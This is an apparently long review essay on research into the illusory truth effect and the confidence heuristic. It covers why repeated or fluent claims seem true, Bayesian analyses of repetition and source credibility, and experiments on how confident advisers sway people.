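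*Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) makes it less likely that strength is the whole explanation. In an experiment, the researchers varied contrast and repetition together and asked some people how true the statements were and others how attractive the statements looked. They reworded the statements so that repetition wouldn't make the words themselves easier to see. For example, "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" became a sentence about Brobdingnag being the second place Gulliver went.

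Repetition affected truth ratings more than contrast did, but contrast affected ratings of appearance more than repetition did. If high contrast only produced less of the same ease than repetition, it should have had the smaller effect on both ratings. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people use whichever kind of ease seems relevant to the question. Alternatively, clear letters may look nicer, and people judging appearance may respond to the letters directly and not to any feeling of ease. To test this, researchers would need to measure how easy the statements felt and compare repetition and contrast at levels that made them feel equally easy.

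So far, the evidence that legibility changes belief is weak. A readable font makes a text quicker to read, but it may not make it more convincing.

### Can people learn that ease means falsehood?

People can draw different conclusions from a feeling of ease, depending on what they believe it means. *When Fluency Signals Truth* (Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless, 2014) describes an experiment in which people recalled childhood events. The experimenters led some of them to believe that pleasant memories come to mind more easily, and others to believe that unpleasant ones do. How easily people remembered events affected how happy they thought their childhood had been, but the direction of the effect depended on what they had been led to believe.

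Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people learn to associate ease with truth because the two usually go together. If so, people should be able to learn the opposite. His participants judged easy statements, such as one calling Aristotle a Japanese philosopher, and learned after each answer whether they were right. All the true statements appeared in faint colours and all the false ones in strong colours. When participants then judged difficult statements without feedback, they believed the faint ones more.

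In another experiment, Unkelbach trained people with colour and then tested them with repetition. They judged new statements as truer than repeated ones. He took this as evidence that they had learned something about ease of processing in general. That would be a striking result for the fluency account, because colour and repetition have little in common apart from making statements easier to process.

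Silva and colleagues found that training reverses the effect of repetition less readily than the effect of colour. In their first experiment, 20 students learned that strong colours meant falsehood, as in Unkelbach's study. Another 25 learned that repetition meant falsehood, as every false statement in their training was one they had already seen and every true one was new. When both groups then judged difficult statements, the students trained with colour called 51 percent of the faint statements true and 46 percent of the strongly coloured ones. The students trained with repetition still favoured the repeated statements, calling 62 percent of them true, compared with 54 percent of the new ones.

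In the second experiment, some students again learned that strong colours meant falsehood, but this time the test varied both colour and repetition. These students applied what they had learned to colour, believing statements in faint colours more than those in strong colours (69 percent against 62). They did not apply it to repetition, and believed repeated statements more than new ones (74 percent against 57).

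Unkelbach's participants may have transferred the lesson because only repetition varied in their test. With no colours to compare, they could have confused ease from repetition with ease from colour. When both kinds were present, students could tell them apart. This result is a problem for the view that all ease feels the same and has the same effect on belief.

Silva and colleagues suggest that the effect of repetition is harder to reverse than the effect of colour because people have spent their lives in surroundings where familiar claims are mostly true. A few dozen trials can't undo that experience, and people have no similar history of linking colour with truth. Repetition also makes a statement's meaning easier to grasp, while colour affects only how easily people see the words, and meaning is more relevant to whether a statement is true.

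Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their students may also have believed repeated statements because they remembered them, without relying on ease. The students correctly recognised 82 percent of the old statements at the end of the second experiment. The groups were also small, and the difference between the two kinds of training in the first experiment only just reached statistical significance. The finding that repetition resists reversal is plausible but needs a larger study.

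People can also learn to stop treating ease as a sign of truth without coming to treat it as a sign of falsehood. Scholl and colleagues pointed out that Unkelbach's easy training statements let people answer from knowledge, so their answers didn't show how much they were using fluency. Scholl and colleagues instead used very obscure statements, all of them true, and invented the feedback. It made legible statements seem to be the true ones for some participants and made legibility seem irrelevant for others. Across five experiments, people relied on legibility more when the feedback had linked it to truth.

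Some people may distrust familiar claims without being trained to. In *The truth revisited*, Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020) reanalysed eight datasets covering 1,105 people. Most people rated repeated statements as more true, but in five of the datasets a minority reliably rated them as less true. The models used in the reanalysis account for chance variation, which makes a single person's score hard to interpret. The fluency account fits the minority's ratings if these people have come to treat ease as a sign that a claim is false, but it doesn't explain why they did.

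### What happens while people decide?

After repetition, people may answer "true" more often because they find the statement more convincing or because they lean towards "true" before considering it. Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, separated these possibilities using a diffusion model, which takes into account response times as well as answers.

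The model treats a decision as a noisy walk between two boundaries, one for "false" and one for "true". The person answers when the walk reaches either boundary. Three of its quantities matter here:

- The *drift rate* (v) is how quickly evidence pushes the walk towards "true". Stump and colleagues link it to conceptual fluency.
- The *starting point* (z) is where the walk begins. Starting closer to "true" is a response bias.
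- The *nondecision time* is the time spent on everything else, such as reading the words and pressing the key. Shorter times suggest greater perceptual fluency.

If the boundaries are a distance a apart, z is the distance from the "false" boundary and the noise has a standard size of 1, then the chance of answering "true" is

P(true) = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

Suppose a is 2. With no drift and a start halfway between the boundaries, the chance of a "true" answer is 50 percent. It rises to about 60 percent if the drift rate increases to 0.2, or if the drift stays at zero and the start moves from 1 to 1.2. Response times can distinguish these two changes, even though the proportion of "true" answers can't. Moving the start closer to "true" makes "true" answers faster than "false" ones, while changing the drift from a central start leaves them equally fast.

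In the first experiment, 75 people judged the truth of new and repeated statements after ten minutes and after a week. Repetition increased the drift rate, shortened the nondecision time and moved the starting point towards "true". All three effects were smaller after a week. Stump and colleagues conclude that conceptual fluency, perceptual fluency and a response bias all contribute to the effect of repetition on belief.

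The finding that repetition shortens nondecision time shows that repeated statements are quicker to take in, but not that this perceptual fluency is why people believe them. Nondecision time isn't in the formula for how often people answer "true", so shortening it only makes them answer sooner. This fits with the studies by Aktepe and Heck, in which people read statements faster but didn't believe them more.

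The second experiment separated reading from judging. Eighty-one people read questions, some of them repeated, and then judged whether one-word answers were correct. They read the repeated questions faster. Once the answer appeared, repetition had no effect on the drift rate, but people still leaned towards "true". When the researchers included reading time in the analysis, the effect on drift returned. The researchers suggest that people may start gathering evidence while still reading the question.

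That is a reasonable interpretation, but it makes the drift result depend on when timing starts. The response bias is the firmer finding, as it appeared in both experiments. It is also the finding that the fluency account explains least specifically, since people could lean towards "true" on familiar questions either because the questions feel easy to process or because they remember seeing them.

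### Does it matter how many people repeat a claim?

To test the consensus account, researchers have to vary the number of speakers while keeping the number of repetitions the same. Roggeveen and Johar did this with customer testimonials for invented Australian products, including a shampoo that supposedly left hair shiny with no residue. In their second experiment, 80 students read some claims twice from the same customer and others from two different customers. Truth ratings for the two kinds of claim averaged 4.30 and 4.29 on a seven-point scale.

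However, the students had barely noticed whether one customer or two had made a repeated claim. When asked how many had made each one, they gave an average of 1.36 when there was one and 1.42 when there were two. The experiment was therefore a weak test of whether people believe a claim more when it comes from two speakers instead of one.

In their third experiment, Roggeveen and Johar used three consumer groups as sources and made the groups' names more prominent. Implausible claims averaged 4.19 on a nine-point scale when new, 4.68 after three statements by one group, and 5.24 after one statement by each of three groups. Only the last rating was reliably higher than the first. For plausible claims, neither repetition nor the number of groups made a reliable difference. Agreement among sources may therefore matter more when a claim sounds unlikely, but the experiment was small, with 60 students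 divided into three groups.

Pillai and Fazio ran three larger experiments with true news headlines, using 718 people in all. Participants saw each repeated headline three times before rating it. In the first experiment, the repetitions either used the same words or came from different news outlets covering the same event. In the second, a photo beside the headline showed who had shared it, and either one person shared it three times or three people shared it once each. The third compared one person repeating the same words with three people each putting the story differently. The average ratings on a six-point scale were:

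| Experiment | New headlines | Same wording or same person | Different wordings or different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.81 |
| People | 3.66 | 3.81 | 3.79 |
| Both | 3.64 | 3.81 | 3.82 |

Repetition raised belief every time, and variety added nothing measurable. The data were about 8 to 12 times more likely if variety made no difference than if it made one, but a small advantage is still possible. In the third experiment, the margin of error allows for three people having added up to about 0.08 points, nearly half of what repetition itself added.

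The first experiment is also evidence against perceptual fluency as the main cause. Pillai and Fazio had expected identical wording to work best, since it makes both the words and the ideas easier to process. It didn't, so the effect seems to come mostly from repeating the idea.

Participants again had trouble keeping track of who had said what. In the second experiment, they estimated that 1.92 people had shared the headlines that came from one person, and 2.11 had shared those that came from three. Poor memory can't fully explain why the number of people made no difference to belief, because it made no difference even among the third of participants who best distinguished the two kinds of headlines.

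Other research shows that people respond to agreement when they can see it directly. Pillai and Fazio cite studies in which people became more likely to accept human-caused climate change after reading that 97 percent of experts agree, and others in which a thread of agreeing comments changed readers' opinions. Their own participants had to notice the agreement across posts scattered among dozens of others. The posts also came from strangers, and participants might have paid more attention to friends or colleagues.

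In the third experiment, Pillai and Fazio also asked what share of social media users would believe each headline. The average estimate was 56 percent for new headlines and 60 percent for repeated ones, whether one person had repeated them or three. So repetition makes a claim seem more widely accepted, regardless of how many people repeat it. People may believe a repeated claim because they think others do, or the same feeling of ease may make it seem both true and popular. The experiments didn't vary perceived agreement separately from repetition, so they don't show which explanation is right. One person repeating a headline raised belief in it about as much as three people did.

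## Is it a mistake to trust what is familiar?

Several psychologists think that trusting familiar claims is a habit worth having, even if it sometimes fails, as it seems to when people give one person's repetition of a claim as much weight as agreement among three people.

Reber and Unkelbach compare trusting familiar statements with a simpler case, judging a city's size by whether one has heard of it. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. German students, who had often heard only of San Diego, did better than American students who knew both cities. Foreign newspapers write more about large cities, so having heard of a distant city is a sign that it is large. Relying on that sign helped the German students whether or not they knew why it worked.

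Reber and Unkelbach judge when such a habit is reasonable by a standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields true beliefs often enough. Reber and Unkelbach take "often enough" to mean better than chance.

### What repetition is worth as evidence

Write T for a claim being true, F for its being false, and R for someone hearing it repeatedly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

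P(T | R) = P(R | T) × P(T) / P(R)

where P(T | R) is the probability that a claim is true given that it was repeated. The same formula holds with F in place of T. Dividing the first by the second removes P(R) and leaves

P(T | R) / P(F | R) = [P(T) / P(F)] × [P(R | T) / P(R | F)]

The odds that a repeated claim is true equal the prior odds (the odds for claims in general) multiplied by the ratio of the rate at which people repeat true claims to the rate at which they repeat false ones. This ratio measures how well repetition indicates truth (its cue validity), and it is above 1 whenever people repeat true claims at a higher rate than false ones.

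Suppose 300 true claims and 100 false ones are going around, so the prior odds are 3 to 1. Three environments with invented repetition rates give these results:

| Environment | True claims repeated | False claims repeated | Ratio | Repeated claims that are true | Unrepeated claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People check before repeating | 40% | 20% | 2 | 86% | 69% |
| People repeat anything | 20% | 20% | 1 | 75% | 75% |
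| A propagandist is at work | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 60% | 80% |

Repetition doubles the odds that a claim is true, from 3 to 1 to 6 to 1, if people check claims before repeating them. But if they repeat claims without checking, a familiar claim is exactly as likely to be true as an unfamiliar one.

The propagandist's environment is the odd one. Most repeated claims there are still true, because true claims were three times as common to begin with. By the better-than-chance standard, someone who believes familiar claims is doing fine. But that person would do better to trust the unfamiliar ones more. (If true and false claims had been equally common, only a third of the repeated claims would be true.)

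### Does the case for trusting repetition hold up?

Reber and Unkelbach's own calculation covers only claims that a person has met before. They assume that meeting a claim makes it equally easy to process whether it is true or false, which amounts to a ratio of 1. In an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl, students called about 59 percent of repeated statements true. Reber and Unkelbach round this to 60 percent and suppose that 90 percent of the repeated statements a person meets are in fact true. The share of correct judgments is then

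0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

Relying on ease of processing to judge statements works better than chance as long as more than half of the statements are true. The researchers conclude that it is justified under that condition.

The calculation gives no reason to believe familiar claims more than unfamiliar ones. Someone who called a random 60 percent of the statements true and the rest false would also be right 58 percent of the time, and someone who called them all true would be right 90 percent of the time. These figures show only that believing people is a good policy when they mostly tell the truth.

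That requires the ratio to be above 1, and Reber and Unkelbach give reasons to think it is. The Great Pyramid has only one true height, and people who get it wrong will give different figures, so the right one should come up most often. Reber and Unkelbach also appeal to the connection between truth, coherence and ease.

A reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's paper suggested a hypothetical case in which only one in a thousand of all possible statements is true, and a third of the true statements become familiar but only one in a thousand of the false ones do. True statements are then about 333 times as likely as false ones to become familiar, and familiarity raises the chance that a statement is true from 0.1 percent to 25 percent. Reber and Unkelbach discuss the example because 25 percent is below half, so a familiar statement is still more likely to be false than true. But familiarity is strong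 evidence of truth in this example.

The pyramid argument assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Popular myths break this assumption because people copy the same false statement from one another, and Reber and Unkelbach make an exception for such established falsehoods. They also had little direct evidence on what people hear in daily life. They cite a study that found errors in under 2 percent of the cancer information it checked on Wikipedia and a professionally reviewed site. This shows that careful reference works are mostly right, but not that people repeat true claims at a higher rate than false ones, which the argument also requires.

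### Do true claims feel easier?

Ease might predict truth even without repetition, if true claims were easier to process in the first place. *Truth feels easy* (Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues, 2021) tested this in five experiments with 712 people. Participants rated statements they knew to be true as easier to read than statements they knew to be false, and correct calculations as easier to read and to listen to than incorrect ones. In the last experiment, the difference appeared independently of how familiar the statements were.

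But when people did not know whether a statement was true, and so needed a cue, true statements felt no easier to read than false ones. This ease seems to come from already believing a claim, so a person who has wrongly learned that capybaras are marsupials should find that claim easy to read.

The experiments suggest how people could have picked up the habit. True statements feel easier to process than false ones when people know which are which, so people may also treat ease as a sign of truth when they are unsure. Nahon and colleagues' results do not support using ease this way.

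### A feed full of false headlines

If people trust repeated claims because most of what they hear is true, they should trust repetition less when that is not the case. Orchinik, Rand and Bhui start from a formal model and test this prediction in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*.

In the model, a source makes a series of statements, drawing each from a stock of possible true and false ones. Its credibility, α, determines how much likelier it is to draw any given true statement than any given false one. Leaving out terms that hardly differ between the two cases, someone who hears a statement n times should believe it with

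odds of truth = prior odds × αⁿ

where the prior odds depend on how plausible the statement sounds. If α is 2 and the statement starts at 50 percent, belief should rise to 67, 80 and then 89 percent over three hearings. The gains get smaller, as they do in experiments with many repetitions. If α is 1, repetition should make no difference. If α is 0.5, a single hearing should lower belief to 33 percent.

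The model assumes that the source is credible but sometimes wrong, and that each statement is an independent draw. If the source were never wrong, hearing a statement a second time would add no evidence. Much of the repetition people meet isn't independent. For example, a newspaper that prints the same agency report on Monday and Thursday hasn't checked it twice.

Orchinik and colleagues note that repetition has larger effects on implausible statements in the model. If one hearing doubles the odds that a statement is true (α = 2), belief in it rises from 20 to 33 percent, but only from 90 to 95 percent if it was already plausible. This need not conflict with the equal effects that Fazio and colleagues reported. The model multiplies every statement's odds by the same number, so the disagreement may be mostly about which scale is used to measure the effect.

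The preregistered experiment randomly assigned 4,947 participants to a mostly true or a mostly false set of news headlines. During three rounds of exposure, they said whether they would like, comment on or share the headlines. Both groups saw the same mix of repeated headlines, three true and three false. Of the other ten headlines, nine were true in the mostly true set and one was true in the mostly false set. Participants then rated their belief in 18 headlines, including the six repeated ones, on a 100-point scale.

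Repetition raised belief by about 2 points across all headlines, and the researchers estimated that the environment influenced this effect by 1.5 points. The effect was much smaller in the mostly false environment. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* reports that most participants there showed no effect, and some believed headlines less if they had seen them before. The researchers also found signs of this adjustment in response times, reflective thinking scores, and the headlines' initial plausibility.

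The averages are better evidence than the majority, because each person rated only six repeated headlines and individual scores are very noisy.

In both conditions, half of the repeated headlines were true. Among the new headlines in the rating phase, 75 percent were true in the mostly true condition and 25 percent in the mostly false one. So in the mostly true condition, repeated headlines were less likely to be true than new ones, yet repetition raised belief more there than in the mostly false condition. People seem to have responded to how often the headlines were true overall, without tracking whether repeated headlines were more likely to be true than new ones.

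A second study, with 2,484 people, used statements from Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The increase in belief from repetition was more strongly related to whether participants trusted the politician than to anything else the researchers measured, including how plausible or surprising the statement was. The researchers didn't assign people a politician to trust, so this is a correlation. If trust does strengthen the effect of repetition, a politician gains most by repeating a falsehood to supporters.

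### Sources that people have reason to distrust

People seem much worse at discounting in other experiments. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 1992 experiment by Begg and colleagues in which participants learned that one voice made only true statements and another only false ones. Later, they still judged the false voice's statements true more often than statements they had never heard.

In the five experiments in *Reading is believing* (2011), students read statements from one reliable and one unreliable source. Statements they had read several times seemed more valid to them than statements they had read once or not at all, regardless of the source. This happened after delays of various lengths, and it made no difference whether students learned that a source was unreliable before or after reading. Repetition helped students remember which source a statement came from, but those who had little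 memory of the source still showed the effect.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for talk by people who don't care whether what they say is true, unlike liars, who know the truth and try to hide it. *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments by Petrocelli, Rice and Curran that compare the two. In the first, 204 students rated the same kinds of statements as truer when they supposedly came from a bullshitter than from a liar, though they trusted an average person most.

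In the second experiment, 293 students rated how interesting 66 statements were, and later judged the truth of 88, some new and some repeated. The researchers told one group (the liar group) that the statements' author had instructions to include obvious lies, and another (the bullshit group) that the author was to write without regard for truth. In every group, students who heard about the instructions before reading showed a smaller repetition effect. Among students who heard only afterwards, the liar group corrected their judgments, but the bullshit group did not and showed the largest repetition effect in the experiment.

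The third experiment, with 318 students, produced the same pattern even though everyone learned that exactly half of the statements were false, so the pattern can't be explained by students expecting a liar to say more false things. Someone who doesn't care about truth repeats true and false claims at the same rate, so the ratio is 1 and repetition should not affect belief. It still influenced the students who learned late. Petrocelli acknowledges, however, that the results concern reactions to a description of the author, not to observed behaviour.

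Repetition has also raised belief in other conditions where people had good reason to ignore it. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) list studies in which the effect persisted even when people were paid for accurate answers or received advice from reliable sources, and add that people tend to underestimate how much repetition affects them. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* found the effect in settings with little advertising and in settings with a lot.

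### Why did people adjust in one experiment and not in the others?

Feedback is one possible explanation. The training experiments with coloured text showed that people can come to distrust easy statements if they learn after each answer whether they were right. But Orchinik and colleagues outline a design that doesn't tell participants which headlines were true. Participants presumably noticed that many of the headlines sounded wrong, which readers can't do with obscure trivia or well-made falsehoods.

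Memory probably matters more. In the headline experiment, each participant saw only one environment of one quality, so they didn't have to remember which source each headline came from. *Reading is believing* and Begg's experiment mixed two sources, so participants had to remember which one had made each statement. If they forget that a statement came from the bad source but it still feels familiar, the familiarity makes it more believable and the source no longer counts against it. This could also explain why an early warning helped Petrocelli's students, who had one author to think about, but not the students in *Reading is believing*, who had two sources.

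Forgetting doesn't explain every case. The students in Petrocelli's bullshit group heard about the author just before judging the statements, all of which came from that author, so they more likely drew the wrong conclusion from what they had heard. A liar's statement is probably false, which is a reason to reject it, but an indifferent speaker's statement could be true, and that possibility seems to have let repetition sway the students.

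One recent result is hard to reconcile with the headline experiment. In *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026) placed unfamiliar statements among others that were either blatantly true or blatantly false. Being surrounded by blatantly false statements lowered people's belief in new and repeated statements alike. In terms of Bayes' rule, participants lowered the prior odds but went on treating repetition as a sign of truth. Warnings did reduce the extra belief that came from repetition. So people notice a dishonest environment, but it isn't yet clear that they usually respond by discounting repetition.

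In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, Nadarevic et al. likewise found that people are more likely to believe a statement if its source is credible or if they have seen it before. They cite work by Jalbert showing that the repetition effect is much larger when participants aren't told how many of the statements are false. Participants in many laboratory experiments are given this information, which people seldom have in ordinary life.

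There is also a formal account on which people haven't learned to trust repetition at all. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) proposes that people judge a claim by calling to mind a few examples of what a speaker might say, and that repeated, recent and emotional claims come to mind too often. The weight it gives each claim is

1 + emotional strength + log(1 + number of repetitions) + recency

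This weight doesn't depend on the speaker's honesty, so on its own it gives no reason to expect the effect to shrink when most headlines are false. The derivation also has a gap. The paper's formula divides each example by its chance of coming to mind, which is the usual way to remove the bias from oversampling, but the account works only if people skip that correction.

### Where an adversary gets in

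Even people who learn to distrust an unreliable environment may do so late. In *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, people who had been reading mostly true headlines made more and faster errors on false ones, and people who had been reading mostly false headlines did the same with true ones. Orchinik (2024), in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, found that expectations formed in one environment carry over into new ones. Most of the news Americans read is true, so an American who joins a forum full of false claims will probably trust it too much at first.

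An adversary can also exploit trust in familiar claims where most repeated claims are true. In the environment where people check before repeating, 120 of the 140 repeated claims were true. If a propagandist adds five repeated falsehoods, the share of repeated claims that are true falls from 86 percent to 83. Trusting familiar claims remains a good habit there, but it also makes readers more likely to believe all five falsehoods.

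Reber and Unkelbach point out that authoritarian governments also suppress true claims so that people never become familiar with them. This lowers the share of familiar claims that are true, even if the government tells no lies.

Trusting what is familiar is safest when people repeat a claim because they have each found it to be true independently. Several colleagues who have each looked something up come close to this. But people hear a slogan many times because one person decided to repeat it, and if they can't recall where they heard it, they can't know to count those repetitions as one.

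## When does expressed confidence persuade, and does relying on it help groups?

People often forget where a familiar claim came from, but they can immediately hear how confident a speaker sounds. The value of that confidence as evidence depends on what the speaker knows and stands to gain.

### Why partners can go by each other's confidence

In 1995 Thomas and McFadyen named the confidence heuristic and analysed it as a game, a situation in which each person's outcome depends on what both people do. As Pulford and colleagues describe it, two partners want the same outcome but have different private evidence about how to get it. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that if both partners speak as confidently as their evidence warrants and follow whoever sounds surer, they exchange information efficiently and reach the best joint decision.

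A small example helps to explain why. Ava and Ben are again choosing between a Thai and an Italian restaurant, but this time Ben has heard something too. Ava's evidence makes her 80 percent sure that the Thai restaurant is better, which is odds of 4 to 1. Ben's evidence makes him 60 percent sure of the Italian one, or 1.5 to 1. If the restaurants seemed equally good beforehand and the two pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule gives

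odds for the Thai restaurant = 4 / 1.5 ≈ 2.7 to 1

or about 73 percent. The answer favours Ava, and it will always favour whichever partner has the stronger evidence, because a larger number divided by a smaller one is more than 1. So by following the surer partner, they choose the same restaurant as they would after sharing all their evidence and doing the sum. It also takes only a few seconds, and it works for evidence that is hard to put into words, such as a feeling that one face looks more like a suspect than another.

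The rule is less reliable in larger groups. If two friends are each 70 percent sure of the Italian restaurant, their combined odds are about 5.4 to 1, which outweighs Ava's 4 to 1. The group should then overrule her even though she is the most confident.

Ben has no reason to bluff, because if he talks Ava into the worse restaurant, he has to eat there too. A used-car dealer who earns a commission on every sale does have a reason. Suppose half the cars for sale are sound, and a friend who is a mechanic says "I'm sure this one is fine" about 80 percent of the sound cars and 20 percent of the bad ones. Hearing this from the friend should raise a buyer's belief that a car is sound from 50 to 80 percent. If the dealer says it about every car, hearing it from the dealer should leave that belief at 50 percent. A buyer who trusts the dealer as much as the friend will be 80 percent sure that a car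 is sound when the chance is only 50 percent.

Economists call a claim "cheap talk" if making it takes no money, effort or risk. When a car dealer praises good and bad cars in the same words, buyers learn to ignore the praise, so the dealer can't use it to tell them that a car is good.

Many advisers have interests somewhere between the friend's and the dealer's. For example, a financial adviser may want clients to do well but also want to keep their business. Pulford and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the heuristic works the same way when people's interests only partly overlap.

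### Do better-informed partners get their way?

Pulford and colleagues ran three experiments in which partners always received the same payoff. In the first, 56 students worked in pairs to identify a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a computer-generated likeness of the suspect that the other couldn't see. On the key trials, one likeness strongly resembled one of the photographs and the other resembled none of them. The students could talk for up to two minutes before each recorded a choice. They earned 40 pence each if both chose the right face, 20 pence each if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they chose different faces.

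The second experiment, with 82 students, used a simpler task. Partners judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target shape, and one of them had a target that made the answer much clearer. The third used the same shapes with 78 students, who talked either face to face or by instant message. The pairs' choices were:

| Experiment | Agreed on the answer the strong evidence pointed to | Agreed on another answer | Disagreed |
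|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 61% | 32% | 7% |
| Shapes | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Shapes, in person or by message | 85% | 10% | 6% |

Talking helped the less-informed partners a great deal. Students with a weak likeness picked the right face 60 percent of the time when they had a partner, compared with 7 percent for other students who did the task alone with a weak likeness. Students with a strong likeness did slightly worse after a discussion (66 percent correct) than those who worked alone (73 percent), presumably because their partners sometimes talked them out of a correct answer.

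Meeting in person rather than typing made no measurable difference, although Pulford and colleagues had expected the heuristic to work better when people could see each other's faces and hear each other's voices. One cue that remains in text is who proposes an answer first. Partners with strong evidence did so on 73 percent of trials. People who proposed first more often were also more persuasive, with similar correlations when their evidence was weak (0.43) and when it was strong (0.40). In the third experiment, people with weak evidence got their way more often if they had dominant personalities and were less open to new experience. So the better-informed partner usually proposed first, but proposing first may also have helped badly informed people persuade their partners.

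These results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of expressed confidence. The researchers varied the evidence people had, and asked how confident they were only after the discussion. Someone with a poor likeness could have given way because they felt unsure, however their partner sounded. *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty* (Wesson, 2005) reports nine linked experiments that instead varied the words speakers used to express confidence. Confident wording influenced people's choices, and people relied on it more when they were less confident themselves. Both the speaker's confidence and the listener's doubt probably contributed to Pulford's results.

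Pulford and colleagues conclude that the heuristic helps truth to emerge among falsehoods, and they mention fake news on social media. This goes beyond their evidence, because their pairs did well when neither partner could gain by misleading the other. Many people who post false news can gain by misleading others, as the car dealer can.

### What happens when a confident adviser is wrong?

Listeners could protect themselves from unjustified confidence by checking how often an adviser is right. In an experiment by Price and Stone (2004), people saw two financial advisers forecast whether each of 24 stocks would rise. The advisers always agreed on the direction, but one gave forecasts 15 percentage points more extreme, saying 80 percent where the other said 65. People preferred this overconfident adviser even though they learned what happened to each stock.

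This may not have been blind trust in confidence. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that the overconfident adviser could easily have looked more accurate. Both advisers favoured the right direction for 18 of the 24 stocks, and each time the more extreme forecast was closer to what happened. To see how this can mislead, suppose a stock really has a 65 percent chance of rising. We can score each forecast by the squared gap between it and the outcome, counting a rise as 1 and a fall as 0. The average penalties are

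forecast of 65 percent: 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65² ≈ 0.23

forecast of 80 percent: 0.65 × 0.20² + 0.35 × 0.80² = 0.25

The bolder adviser is closer 65 percent of the time but has a larger average error, because the misses are so large. Someone who only counts how often each adviser came closer will pick the wrong one.

Sah and colleagues designed a task that made errors easier to see. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, received advice, and could then revise their guesses. They had a financial incentive to be accurate, and they believed that the adviser had seen a full-body picture. Some advisers were about 95 percent sure of their answers and others about 30 percent sure. Independently of this, some were right every time and others were wrong by at least 20 pounds on the trials that tested them. The researchers measured an adviser's influence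 as

influence = |final guess − first guess| / |advice − first guess|

so a person who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 164 has a score of 14/20, or 0.7.

In the first study, 184 participants guessed people's weights and then learned the actual weights. They rated advisers who were confident and wrong as the least credible, at 2.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who were unsure and wrong. Advisers who were right got 4.0 if they were confident and 3.7 if they were unsure. Accurate advisers also influenced participants' guesses more than inaccurate ones did (0.84 against 0.54), but confidence had no reliable effect on influence.

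The second study, with 377 people, varied whether they could find out how accurate the adviser was. Some learned this for free after every photograph, some never learned it, and some could buy the information with one of the lottery tickets they were trying to win. The average influence scores were:

| Information about accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
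| Unavailable | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference was reliable only in the last two rows. When people had no information about accuracy, right and wrong advisers had almost the same influence (0.77 and 0.79), while confidence moved people about an additional third of the distance to the advice. In that condition, confidence persuaded people regardless of whether the advice was right.

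People who could buy information did so only 22 percent of the time. They were less likely to check confident advisers, who most needed checking. Only 35 percent of people with a confident adviser ever bought information, compared with 53 percent of those with an unsure one. Among people who never bought any, a confident adviser had about twice as much influence as an unsure one (0.83 against 0.42). Among those who did, the adviser's confidence had no effect on influence. People chose whether to buy, so buyers and non-buyers may have differed in other ways. But the researchers assigned advisers at random, so the effect of confidence on buying is causal.

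The second study also found that people who had no information about accuracy rated confident advisers as only slightly more credible than unsure ones (3.5 against 3.2), yet moved almost all the way to the confident advisers' advice. People may therefore sound sceptical of a confident adviser and still follow the advice. But the participants had been told that the adviser had seen a better picture, so following the advice was sensible.

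Wesson also found that feedback greatly reduced the influence of confident speakers but did not eliminate it. The speakers in her experiments expressed confidence in everyday phrases instead of percentages, which makes the finding more relevant to ordinary conversation.

### Can people judge an adviser without knowing the answers?

Outside the laboratory, people often never find out whether advice was right. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people then use their own judgments to decide how much to trust an adviser. If an adviser disagrees with you, you have more reason to trust them less next time when you were certain of your answer than when you were only guessing.

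In the first experiment, 46 people judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. They then heard from one of four virtual advisers, who differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence matched it. People valued the accurate and well-calibrated advisers more, whether or not they learned the right answers.

The reason this can work is that two people who are each usually right will usually agree. If the judge is right with probability a, the adviser with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

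ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A judge who is right 70 percent of the time will agree with an 80-percent adviser on 62 percent of trials, and with a 60-percent adviser on 54 percent. This 8-point gap is smaller than the 20-point difference in accuracy, but noticeable over many trials. Sah's participants had only five photographs and a single adviser, which may be why they couldn't tell good advice from bad without feedback.

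The method fails when the judge and adviser make the same mistakes. An adviser who has read the same misleading article as the judge might always agree and seem infallible, but be right only 70 percent of the time. Pescetelli and Yeung found such distortions when they made advisers' and participants' errors overlap. They expect such overlap to be common online, where people can choose to hear from others who share their information.

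### When confidence makes a speaker look worse

Some people take high confidence as a bad sign. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) reports experiments on financial advice, product performance and sports results. People who scored low on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers, thought that highly confident forecasters were more expert. People who scored high tended to see high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless it seemed possible for a forecaster to be nearly certain in that situation.

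That exception suggests how the more reflective people were reasoning. Nobody can be 95 percent sure who will win an evenly matched game, so a forecaster who claims that much confidence probably doesn't understand how uncertain the game is. High confidence that the sun will rise tomorrow doesn't suggest any such misunderstanding.

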